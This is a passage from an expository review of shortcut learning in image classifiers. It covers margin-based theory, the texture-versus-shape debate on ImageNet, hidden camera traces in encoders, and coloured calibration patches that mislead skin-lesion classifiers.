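The example with two numbers is unrealistic because colour always matches the class in training. If we add one picture with shape 1 and colour −3, its score, $w_s - 3w_c$, must also reach 1. The shortest weights that satisfy both conditions are 1 for shape and 0 for colour, so a single exception removes colour from the widest-margin solution. Real collections contain plenty of exceptions, such as cows on sand, and networks still learn the shortcut.

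Puli and colleagues show that irrelevant detail can determine whether a classifier relies on a shortcut over a feature that predicts better. Each of their toy pictures consists of 300 numbers. One number, ±1, always indicates the correct class. Another, ±10, is a shortcut that matches the class 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 are random. They train a linear classifier on 1,000 such pictures and test it on 1,000 more in which the shortcut matches the class only 10% of the time.

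After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier classified every training picture correctly but fewer than 40% of the test pictures, which is worse than guessing. It scored about 90% on the test pictures where the shortcut pointed to the correct class and about 30% on the exceptions, even though the core feature predicted the class perfectly. The training loss was almost zero, so the optimiser hadn't got stuck.

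The classifier had used the shortcut for most training pictures and memorised the exceptions by their random numbers. Memorising an exception takes only small weights. If the exception's 298 random numbers are used as weights, its score changes by the sum of their squares, about 298, while the score of any other picture changes by only about 17 in either direction, because the products mostly cancel. A scaled-down copy of these weights can therefore correct the exception with little effect on the other pictures. By a rough calculation for a single exception, the shortcut plus the memorised pattern needs weights with a squared length of about 0.04, whereas the core feature alone needs 1. The search for a wide margin thus favours the shortcut, even though it is sometimes wrong. The memorised pattern doesn't help with new pictures, because their random numbers are different.

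Puli and colleagues prove that the widest-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when fewer than a tenth of the training pictures are exceptions, the shortcut's values are large enough, and there are enough random numbers relative to the number of exceptions. This classifier had only 300 weights for 1,000 training pictures, so shortcut learning doesn't require more weights than pictures, although many researchers blame it on that excess.

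Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of wide ones, so that every training picture gets the same score on its correct side. A classifier that uses the shortcut tends to fail this condition because it gives higher scores to ordinary pictures than to exceptions. In the toy problem, when each picture is described by fewer numbers than there are training pictures, the only linear classifier that meets the condition uses the core feature alone. Puli and colleagues try four loss functions that discourage scores from growing beyond a certain point, including the penalty on squared scores from Pezeshki and colleagues.

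Equal margins wouldn't help in the original example, where shape is ±1 and colour is ±3, because many pairs of weights give every picture a score of 1, including 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for colour. The method relies on exceptions to the shortcut, so it can't correct a shortcut that has no exceptions in the training data.

The four losses also improved results on photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. With settings chosen using group labels, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, and the new losses reached between 79.4% and 82.8%, averaged over two runs. Without group labels, ordinary training fell to 57.5% and the new losses to between 70.3% and 76.7%, so their advantage grew.

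The benefit measured in such comparisons depends partly on how carefully researchers tuned ordinary training. Puli and colleagues found that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, and reached 72.8% after tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported that their penalty raised worst-group accuracy on the same dataset from 40.4% to 83.2%, so better settings might have closed much of that gap without the penalty.

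### Predictive power and ease of extraction

In both toy problems so far, the shortcut has larger values than the core feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They object that the notion of strength in *Gradient Starvation* mixes the two.

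To vary availability and predictiveness independently, they draw a shortcut value and a core value for each example from overlapping bell curves, one for each class. The sign of the core value indicates the correct class 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut value does so equally often or less. They then spread each value over 100 input numbers and multiply the shortcut's part by an amplification factor, which makes it more available without making it more predictive. After training, they test the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values and compare its answers with those of the best possible classifier. The difference is called the shortcut bias, and it is above zero if the network relies on the shortcut more than the best classifier does.

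The comparison is necessary because some reliance on the shortcut is correct. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best classifier still uses it, but gives the core value about two and a half times as much weight. Networks with amplified shortcuts relied on them more than the best classifier would. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it predicted less well. The bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear classifiers, but adding a single layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

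Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour carried the shortcut value, and the square's colour carried the core value. Making the circle larger made its colour more available. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. A photograph's background usually covers more pixels than the object, which may be one reason networks use the background.

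Simplicity, like size, can make a feature more available. Other researchers had found that networks rely more on features with a simple relation to the label, known as simplicity bias. Colour is simpler than shape in this sense, because a single pixel is enough to show it. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compares such features directly. In its training pictures of simple figures, colour, shape, size and orientation each identify the class perfectly. In the test pictures the four features vary independently, so the network's answers show which one it is using.

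All three kinds of network relied most on colour, in ten runs each. Their answers matched colour nearly 100% of the time. For two of the networks, the answers matched each of the other features only 33% of the time, which is chance for three classes. The third, a convolutional network with 20 layers, also learned something about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the comparison, the networks relied most on size.

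Scimeca and colleagues found that weight settings that classify by colour take up much more of the space of possible weights than settings that classify by orientation. The loss around them is also flatter, so small changes to the weights increase it less. An optimiser that starts at random is therefore more likely to end up at a colour solution. They connect this with descriptive complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule, because theory suggests that far more weight settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Broadly, the networks relied more on features with lower estimated complexity. On photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than gender or age when all three predicted the label equally well, so the easiest feature to learn can also be the one that people least want a classifier to use.

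### Where the explanations disagree

The results conflict most clearly on linear classifiers. Hermann and colleagues find them nearly unbiased and prove that availability has no effect on linear networks in a simplified setting. But a large shortcut made both the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues and the one with weights 0.1 and 0.3 do worse than chance.

The data probably explain the difference. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues the bell curves overlap, so no straight boundary separates the classes and there is no margin to widen. A linear classifier then has a single best fit. Multiplying the shortcut by ten cuts its weight in that fit to a tenth, and every answer stays the same. In the other two problems the classes are separable, so infinitely many boundaries fit perfectly, and the preference for small weights selects one that relies more on large features. A linear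 classifier can therefore be biased or unbiased, depending on whether more than one boundary fits the training data best. Non-linear networks showed the bias even with overlapping classes, which a margin argument for linear classifiers doesn't explain.

Puli and colleagues also doubt that simplicity bias is enough to explain why networks rely on shortcuts. They cite a proof by Shah and colleagues (2020) that networks learn a linear feature before a non-linear one, but the proof concerns the beginning of training and doesn't explain why a better feature fails to catch up later. In Puli and colleagues' toy problem, both features are linear and equally simple, so simplicity can't explain why the network favours the shortcut.

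They argue against gradient starvation on the grounds that one assumption in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory doesn't hold for their own toy data. The penalty on scores works there anyway, which they attribute to equal margins, while Pezeshki and colleagues attribute its success to features no longer interfering with each other. Both accounts lead to the same penalty, so an improvement on photographs doesn't show which is right.

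The word "margin" can also cause confusion. In the toy data of Pezeshki and colleagues, ordinary training put the boundary very close to the points, which seems to contradict a preference for wide margins. They explain that the preference applies to distances between the network's internal representations. Two pictures can have representations that are far apart even if they differ by only a few pixels.

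### When networks give up a shortcut

Two papers from 2026 examine how reliance on a shortcut changes during training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) use a version of Colored MNIST without flipped labels, in which colour matches the class of the digit (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) in 90% of the images. Colour alone accounts for 25.43% of the variation in pixel values, and the class of the digit for 16.61%. The networks learned colour quickly at first, and the digit became dominant only later.

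The gap is probably wider than these two percentages suggest, because the classes differ in colour as well as in shape. The average colours of the two classes are 80% as far apart as pure red and pure green, and the variation grows with the square of that distance. Colour should therefore produce about $0.8^2 \times 25.43 \approx 16.3$ of the 16.61 points, leaving only about 0.3 for shape. This is plausible because the average image of the digits 0 to 4 is a blur that looks much like the average of 5 to 9.

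Li and colleagues then model training as a game in which each picture is a player. A picture can push the network towards using colour or towards using the digit, and it tends to switch to whichever reduces its own loss more. Their analysis predicts that the network will come to rely on colour if each training step uses all the pictures, but on the digit if each step uses a small random batch, as is normal in practice. The analysis assumes that separate parts of the network handle colour and digits. In support of this, they found three units for the digit and one for colour in a 32-unit layer of a very small network.

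In their experiment, both ways of training fitted the training pictures perfectly. Accuracy on new pictures with the same colour pattern was 97.10% after training on all the pictures at once and 98.06% after training in batches of 128. The difference looks small because colour misleads in only a tenth of the pictures. If all the mistakes fell on that tenth, accuracy there would be about 71% and 81%. They also found that adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, which fits Puli and colleagues' account that noise lets a classifier memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut.

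Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that weight decay eventually drives a network away from the shortcut. They assume that a shortcut requires larger weights than the core feature. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, so the network should abandon the shortcut after a delay of roughly

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{core}}},$$

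where $V$ is the squared length of the weights that each solution needs and $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinking. With too little weight decay the network should keep the shortcut, and with too much it should learn nothing.

One experiment used small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, with a coloured border that signalled the class. When the border was right in half of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without borders was 78.2%. It fell to 74.8% when the border was right 80% of the time, to 58.5% at 95%, and to 10.2%, about chance, when the border was always right. At least when a shortcut is this easy, a network needs some training pictures that contradict it in order to learn other features.

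The evidence for the theory is weak. Truong and Truong report that accuracy peaks at medium weight decay, but their figures for the main network are 58% to 69% with little weight decay and 55% to 58% with a medium amount. A larger network's accuracy did peak at medium weight decay, at 78.1%, compared with 73.9% and 74.7% on either side. The delay didn't depend on weight decay in the way the formula predicts. On pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, the network kept relying on the background, and worst-group accuracy stayed below 10% at every setting.

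The central assumption is also doubtful. The paper claims in one place that shortcuts need larger weights and in another that they need smaller ones. In the example with two numbers, the weights that rely on colour have length 0.316 and those that use only shape have length 1, so weight decay favours colour. The theorem of Puli and colleagues supports the same conclusion as long as exceptions are rare. However, each additional exception to memorise increases the weights needed, and with enough exceptions the core feature could become the solution with smaller weights. Weight decay might therefore help on some datasets and do harm on others.

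### Early and late layers

If one part of a network were responsible for a shortcut, a rule could change that part and leave the rest alone. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigate whether such a part exists. They divide each network into six blocks of layers and train some blocks on clean pictures and others on pictures with a shortcut. In one combination, the early blocks learn from clean pictures and the late blocks from shortcut pictures. If this network makes fewer errors on clean test pictures than one trained only on shortcut pictures, the early blocks of the second network must have been encoding the shortcut. The opposite combination shows how much of the core feature the early blocks lose when they learn from shortcut pictures.

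These experiments used four kinds of network and three image collections: small photographs with a handwritten digit in one corner that signalled the class, birds on land or water, and celebrity faces. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while late layers mostly lost the core feature. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the blocks' separate contributions generally did not add up to it, because the layers depend on one another.

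Truong and Truong assume that the output layer carries most of a simple shortcut, and they expect that layer to lose it first. In their coloured-border experiment, the output layer's weights did shrink more, by 45% from their peak compared with 31% for the first layer. But weight size is an indirect measure, and Tsoy and Konstantinov, who measure errors, find the shortcut mainly in the early layers.

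The pattern also varied widely between collections and types of network. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore recommend choosing case by case which layers to freeze or retrain, and doubt that one choice will work everywhere.

### From toy problems to large networks

In a toy problem, the researcher decides how many features there are, how well each predicts the label and how large its values are. Nobody can list the features of a photograph this way, because fur, grass, light and outline overlap, and there is no agreed way to measure how available each is to a particular network. Researchers can use the theories to explain a shortcut after somebody has found it, but they can't yet predict which shortcut a large network will learn from a new collection of images.

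The proofs also apply to simpler models than the networks people use. Puli and colleagues prove their theorem for linear classifiers, while Pezeshki and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues use an approximation for very wide networks, whose internal features hardly change during training. The features of large networks do change, and many of these networks have already been trained on millions of other pictures. That earlier training might make shape or texture easier to extract. A problem with two fixed features can't show which, so researchers have to test trained networks on photographs in which colour, texture and shape indicate different classes.

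## Everyday photographs: how far networks rely on colour, texture and shape

ImageNet, the collection used to train most well-known image networks, contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and concluded that the networks mostly follow texture. The common view had been that networks recognise objects by shape, first finding edges and then combining them into parts such as wheels and windows. Researchers were still arguing about the 2018 conclusion in 2026.

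### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, gives "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses are a lemur and a black swan.

The whole set, called the cue-conflict test, has 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories. The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects on a white background with 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or many bottles side by side. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. After reading that no answer was right or wrong, ten people saw each blended picture for a fraction of a second and clicked one of 16 category icons.

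The score leaves out answers that match neither object. Among the remaining answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks, all older convolutional ones, chose it much less often: AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The researchers had first tested people and networks on pictures without texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings, but such pictures look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks might have done worse only because the style was unfamiliar. Both people and networks recognised grey versions of the original photographs about as well as the coloured ones.

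Texture is enough to classify a large part of ImageNet. One variant of ResNet-50 classifies a picture only by adding up evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. The right class is still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

### Objections to the forced choice

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the test measures which feature a network follows when two conflict, not how much it needs each feature in an ordinary photograph. A network that follows texture over shape may still recognise an object when the texture is removed. The test also sorts every answer into shape or texture, so it cannot measure reliance on colour.

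They also criticise the pictures. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so the picture may contain more of the elephant than its skin. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Many of the textures are therefore unclear even to people.

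The size of the measured preference for texture also depends partly on which classes the network can choose from. When convolutional networks can choose among all 1,000 classes, they name the shape in 4% of the blended pictures on average and the texture in 21%. When the choice is restricted to preselected classes, the figures are 20% and 30%. The networks favour texture in both cases, but shape's share of the combined shape and texture answers, calculated from these averages, rises from 16% to 40%. This share doesn't show how much a network recognises overall. As Kim and colleagues point out, 8% shape and 2% texture give the same score as 80% and 20%.

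### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues damage one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains, rather than making features compete. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into squares and shuffle them. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact, such as a head or a wheel. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. To suppress texture, they apply a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour they convert the picture to greyscale.

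Twenty people and twelve networks classified photographs from 16 ImageNet categories. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and six of the networks kept. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and MobileNetV3 is a small one. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The CLIP network is also a vision transformer, but it was trained to match pictures with their captions.

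| | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

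Breaking up an object's parts hurt every network's performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of those parts, and have no built-in bias towards texture.

Removing colour reduced accuracy the least in eleven of the twelve networks. Accuracy on greyscale pictures ranged from 85.9% of the original for MobileNetV3 to 98.7% for EfficientNet, which is also a convolutional network. By contrast, networks in the toy experiments of Scimeca and colleagues relied almost completely on colour. This is probably because colour identified every class in those pictures, whereas cars and dogs in everyday photographs come in many colours.

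When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 22% were exceptions to the average, depending on colour at least as much as on texture. Sunglasses and coffeepots were among those that depended unusually strongly on colour. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images generally lost much more accuracy without colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

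Newer training made more difference than newer architecture. When the parts in each picture were broken up, ResNet-50 kept 27.6% of its accuracy, but the same network trained with a modern recipe kept 61.8%, close to ConvNeXtV2 and ViT. EfficientNet kept only 24.0%, despite its own elaborate training. CLIP's results were closest to people's, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions makes a model rely more on a picture's meaning than on its surface details.

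Some of this improvement may be an artefact. Modern training methods often erase random rectangles from pictures or paste in pieces of other pictures, so these networks have already been trained on images that look a little like shuffled squares. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Shuffling also creates hard edges between the squares. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew only the grid lines onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy when only the lines were added and 6.9% after full shuffling. They correctly conclude that the lines don't explain the whole effect, but by these figures the lines could account for about half of the loss in the basic network and two thirds in the one with modern training. The lines also interrupt the object's contours slightly, so this comparison does not isolate the effect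 of the edges.

### Replies from 2026

Smoothing and shuffling may also differ in how much useful information they destroy. If shuffling destroys more, accuracy will fall further even in a network that uses shape and texture equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these still separate the 16 categories after the damage:

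$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}$$

The scatter between categories measures how far apart their averages lie, and the scatter within categories measures how widely each category's pictures spread around its average. A Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0 means that the damage has not made the categories harder to separate.

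Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared results for blurred and warped pictures with a similar SDI. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. By this measure, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

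The matching may not have reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the two transformations. In their figures for one fixed strength of each, without matching, blurring reduced accuracy more than warping in four of the five networks. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3% after warping. Blurring also damages edges. On a scale where 1 means unchanged edges, Burgert and colleagues give this kind of blur 0.58 and their own smoothing filter 0.86. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from damage to shape.

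The two studies agree on colour. Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks and five transformers, and turning the pictures grey reduced the accuracy of all ten less than any other change did. The convolutional networks kept 91.5% of their accuracy on average, and the transformers kept 96.1%.

Kim and colleagues designed a test in which each picture shows only shape or only texture, instead of blending the two. Its 6,000 pictures come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The score for each picture is one divided by the rank the network gives the correct class, so second place scores 1/2. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, where 0.5 is an exact balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The balance probably depends on the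 choice of classes, since harder textures would have lowered the measured preference for texture.

Part of the dispute is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues contrast texture with the shape of the whole object, and they count many bottles side by side as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the form of small parts as shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognises objects mainly by small pieces and relies less than people do on how the pieces are arranged.

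### A rule against texture

Geirhos and colleagues also tried to make a network use shape. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, and kept the labels. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the class. Training on it adds the rule that texture must not affect the predicted class, just as training on recoloured photographs of shirts and trousers adds a rule about colour.

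As intended, the rule raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers on the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%. Small patches were also no longer enough to classify the pictures. The variant limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for only 10.0% of the repainted pictures, compared with 79.0% for the full network.

The effect on accuracy depended on how strictly the researchers applied the rule. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its score on a separate task, finding objects in a photograph and drawing boxes around them:

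| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs only | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points. Texture helps to tell ImageNet classes apart, so some loss was to be expected, but the painted look of the training pictures may also have contributed. Mixing in the original photographs reduced the loss to 1.5 points. A final round of training on photographs alone turned it into a gain of 0.6 points, but that round added 60 passes through ImageNet, and the longer training might explain such a small gain. The final round also made texture useful again, so the rule against relying on texture was weakest in the most accurate network.

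The benefits were clearer on damaged pictures. On a benchmark with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, snow and fog, training on both collections lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3, even though training included none of them. Blurring was an exception in separate tests, where the network trained only on repainted pictures did worse than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges.

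They credit the greater robustness to shape, but later work casts doubt on this. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues suggesting that repainting can make networks more robust whether or not it makes them use shape more. They also cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways and found that the more accurate ones tended to be better at using both shape and texture.

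### Slow changes across the picture

A network may rely on something other than shape, texture or colour, which are categories that people find natural. The discrete cosine transform, the calculation behind JPEG compression, rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading from one side of the picture to the other, and high frequencies describe fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) deletes some of these frequencies from all training and test pictures, trains a new network each time, and measures how accuracy changes.

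Most of the pictures have no clear object and show things such as tissue under a microscope, fabrics and types of ground. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, although finer detail predicted the class better. Deleting the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on pictures from the same source and by up to 40% on pictures with artificial fog. Unlike the rule against colour in Colored MNIST, this rule improved results even without a distribution shift. The networks had apparently relied on the low frequencies because these were easy to learn, like the large circle in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

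Results on everyday photographs were more mixed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of objects and animals, deleting low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6% (standard deviation 0.3%). The NICO++ collection shows subjects such as rabbits and flowers in six settings, including grass, rock and water. When Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on four settings and tested it on each of the other two, the same deletion raised accuracy by 8% on one and 4% on the other. This suggests that low frequencies in everyday photographs do more harm when the background changes between training and testing.

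### Camera traces in large image encoders

Many programs now use a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use. These encoders seem to do better than older networks on tests of visible features. In the table above, CLIP's profile is almost the same as that of people. On the new test by Kim and colleagues, three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, all relied more on shape than on texture. So did three versions of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels or captions.

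But encoders can also use features that people don't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, study the traces that cameras and editing programs leave in pixels. A simple classifier given only an encoder's output can often predict how strongly a picture was compressed or which make of camera took it.

Stojnić and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning. In Re-LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web, football photographs tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and wedding photographs and pictures of glasses tend to be taken at different apertures. Traces of these settings in an image therefore help to predict its caption, even if only slightly.

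To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened such a link themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how often its pictures received that setting instead of a random one. A weak link had no noticeable effect on ResNet-50's accuracy on normal pictures, but a strong one lowered it. On test pictures with the same link, accuracy rose instead, so an ordinary held-back test set would have made the shortcut look like an improvement. The network also revealed more about resizing and the make of the camera, neither of which the researchers had linked to the classes, so it had apparently learned to use faint pixel traces in general.

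In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures from Re-LAION-2B. The link between camera settings and topic was weaker than usual in one set, natural in another and stronger than usual in the third. They trained networks on the pictures and captions in each set, as CLIP was trained, and then had each network match photographs of the same subject taken with different kinds of camera. The stronger the link had been in training, the more the kind of camera tended to interfere with the matching.

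They tried two corrections. The first changes the training pictures by randomly altering their colours, blurring them and turning some grey. Used together, these changes greatly reduced sensitivity to compression and camera settings. They also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 44.2% to 45.0% on damaged pictures.

The second correction leaves the encoder unchanged and adds one layer after it. Training adjusts this layer until a classifier can no longer predict the JPEG setting from its output, while keeping that output close to the encoder's original output. Although the layer targets only compression, it also made the encoders less sensitive to other traces, and they recognised objects as well as before or slightly better. On sketches and other unusual pictures, it often helped the encoders that were most sensitive to the traces, such as CLIP, but sometimes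 lowered the accuracy of DINOv2, which was already less sensitive.

The traces are useful for some purposes. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks with the strongest artificial link to compression were also better at telling computer-generated pictures from real photographs, which depends on faint differences between pixels. A rule that removes the traces may therefore help a program that recognises animals but harm one that looks for fakes.

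## Skin lesions: coloured patches that signal a benign diagnosis

Unlike camera traces, some shortcuts are easy to see. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large archive of close-up pictures of moles and other skin lesions, which researchers use to train classifiers to separate malignant (cancerous) lesions from benign ones. A large coloured oval appears beside the lesion in many of the benign pictures but in none of the malignant ones.

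In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) count 8,973 oval patches in 19,298 benign images and none in 2,506 malignant ones. They describe the patches as colour calibration charts. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces them to a study of moles in children, in which investigators placed them next to healthy lesions. The image archive combines pictures from many independent groups, so a patch mostly shows which group took the picture.

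A program that only checked for a patch would reach an AUC of 0.73. It would rank every malignant picture above the 46% of benign pictures that have a patch, and tie it with the rest. To do better, a classifier must also use features of the lesion, because patches can't distinguish the other 10,325 benign pictures from the malignant ones.

A coloured patch would mislead a classifier when it appears beside a malignant lesion. The archive has no such pictures, so worst-group accuracy can't measure this risk.

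### Painting the patches out

Nauta and colleagues therefore made the missing test pictures themselves. They first trained an ordinary VGG16 classifier, keeping its pretrained early layers fixed and training only the last layers on the skin pictures. The classifier labels a lesion malignant when the predicted probability of malignancy is above 0.4. They chose this low cut-off to catch more cancers.

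Nauta and colleagues hid the patches by inpainting, in which a second network fills a marked hole with plausible pixels. Covering a patch with a black or grey box would be simpler, but a classifier that has never seen such boxes may react to the box itself. They trained the inpainting network on lesion pictures without patches, cutting random oval holes near the edges, so that it learned to paint only skin. When removing a patch, they made the hole slightly larger than the patch, because a leftover coloured rim might have led the network to redraw it.

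To check that painting alone doesn't change the answers much, they painted random ovals into test pictures that had no patch. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559. Many of the largest changes occurred where an oval covered part of the lesion.

Painting out real patches had a much larger effect. The probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of the benign pictures, by 0.27 on average, and specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The classifier had been using the patches, but it still classified about four in five of these lesions as benign without them.

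The classifier's specificity was only 0.537 on benign pictures that never had a patch, 46 points lower than on benign pictures with patches. Painting out the patches removes only 21 points of that gap. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the lesions photographed with patches may be more clearly benign. The pictures from the children's study may also share other features, such as the camera or the magnification, that the classifier can use.

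This difference doesn't show up in the usual test, which uses a single specificity for the whole test set. That figure is 0.750, which sounds acceptable, but the classifier is nearly perfect on pictures with patches and raises false alarms on almost half of the other benign pictures.

### Pasting patches in

The more dangerous error is calling a cancer benign. To test for it, Nauta and colleagues cut patches out of benign pictures and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded pictures in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test pictures.

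The classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191 when the researchers added a patch. It recognised about 320 of the 361 cancers without the patch and 69 with it, so it missed 78% of the cancers it had recognised before.

A pasted patch also hides some skin, which might have contained useful information. To check whether this explained the large drops, the researchers painted ordinary skin over the same area in each picture. The large drops did not recur, so the patch itself had caused them.

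Nobody knows how often a coloured patch would appear beside a malignant lesion in practice. But a clinic that adopted calibration charts for all its patients would produce such images, and the classifier's test scores would not have revealed the risk.

### Retraining on pictures without patches

The first correction edits the data. Nauta and colleagues painted out every patch in the training pictures and trained the same kind of classifier again. The table compares the two classifiers:

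| Test pictures | Measure | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, patch visible | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Malignant, selected for pasting | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

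Retraining barely changed ordinary performance and almost removed the effect of painting out a patch beside a benign lesion. But pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion still reduced sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, even though the retrained classifier's training images contained no patches.

Nauta and colleagues suggest that painting the patches out of the training pictures makes them so unfamiliar that the classifier's answers become unreliable when one appears. This is plausible because the fixed early layers can still respond to a coloured oval, and the last layers were never trained to ignore that response. A clothing shop that recolours its pictures trains the classifier on many colours with every label, whereas painting out the patches removes them from both classes, so the training data don't determine how the classifier should respond to a patch.

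The classifier's predicted probability of malignancy fell in 93.4% of the pictures. If unfamiliarity had merely made the predictions erratic, the probability should have risen about as often as it fell, so something about the patches still shifted its predictions towards benign.

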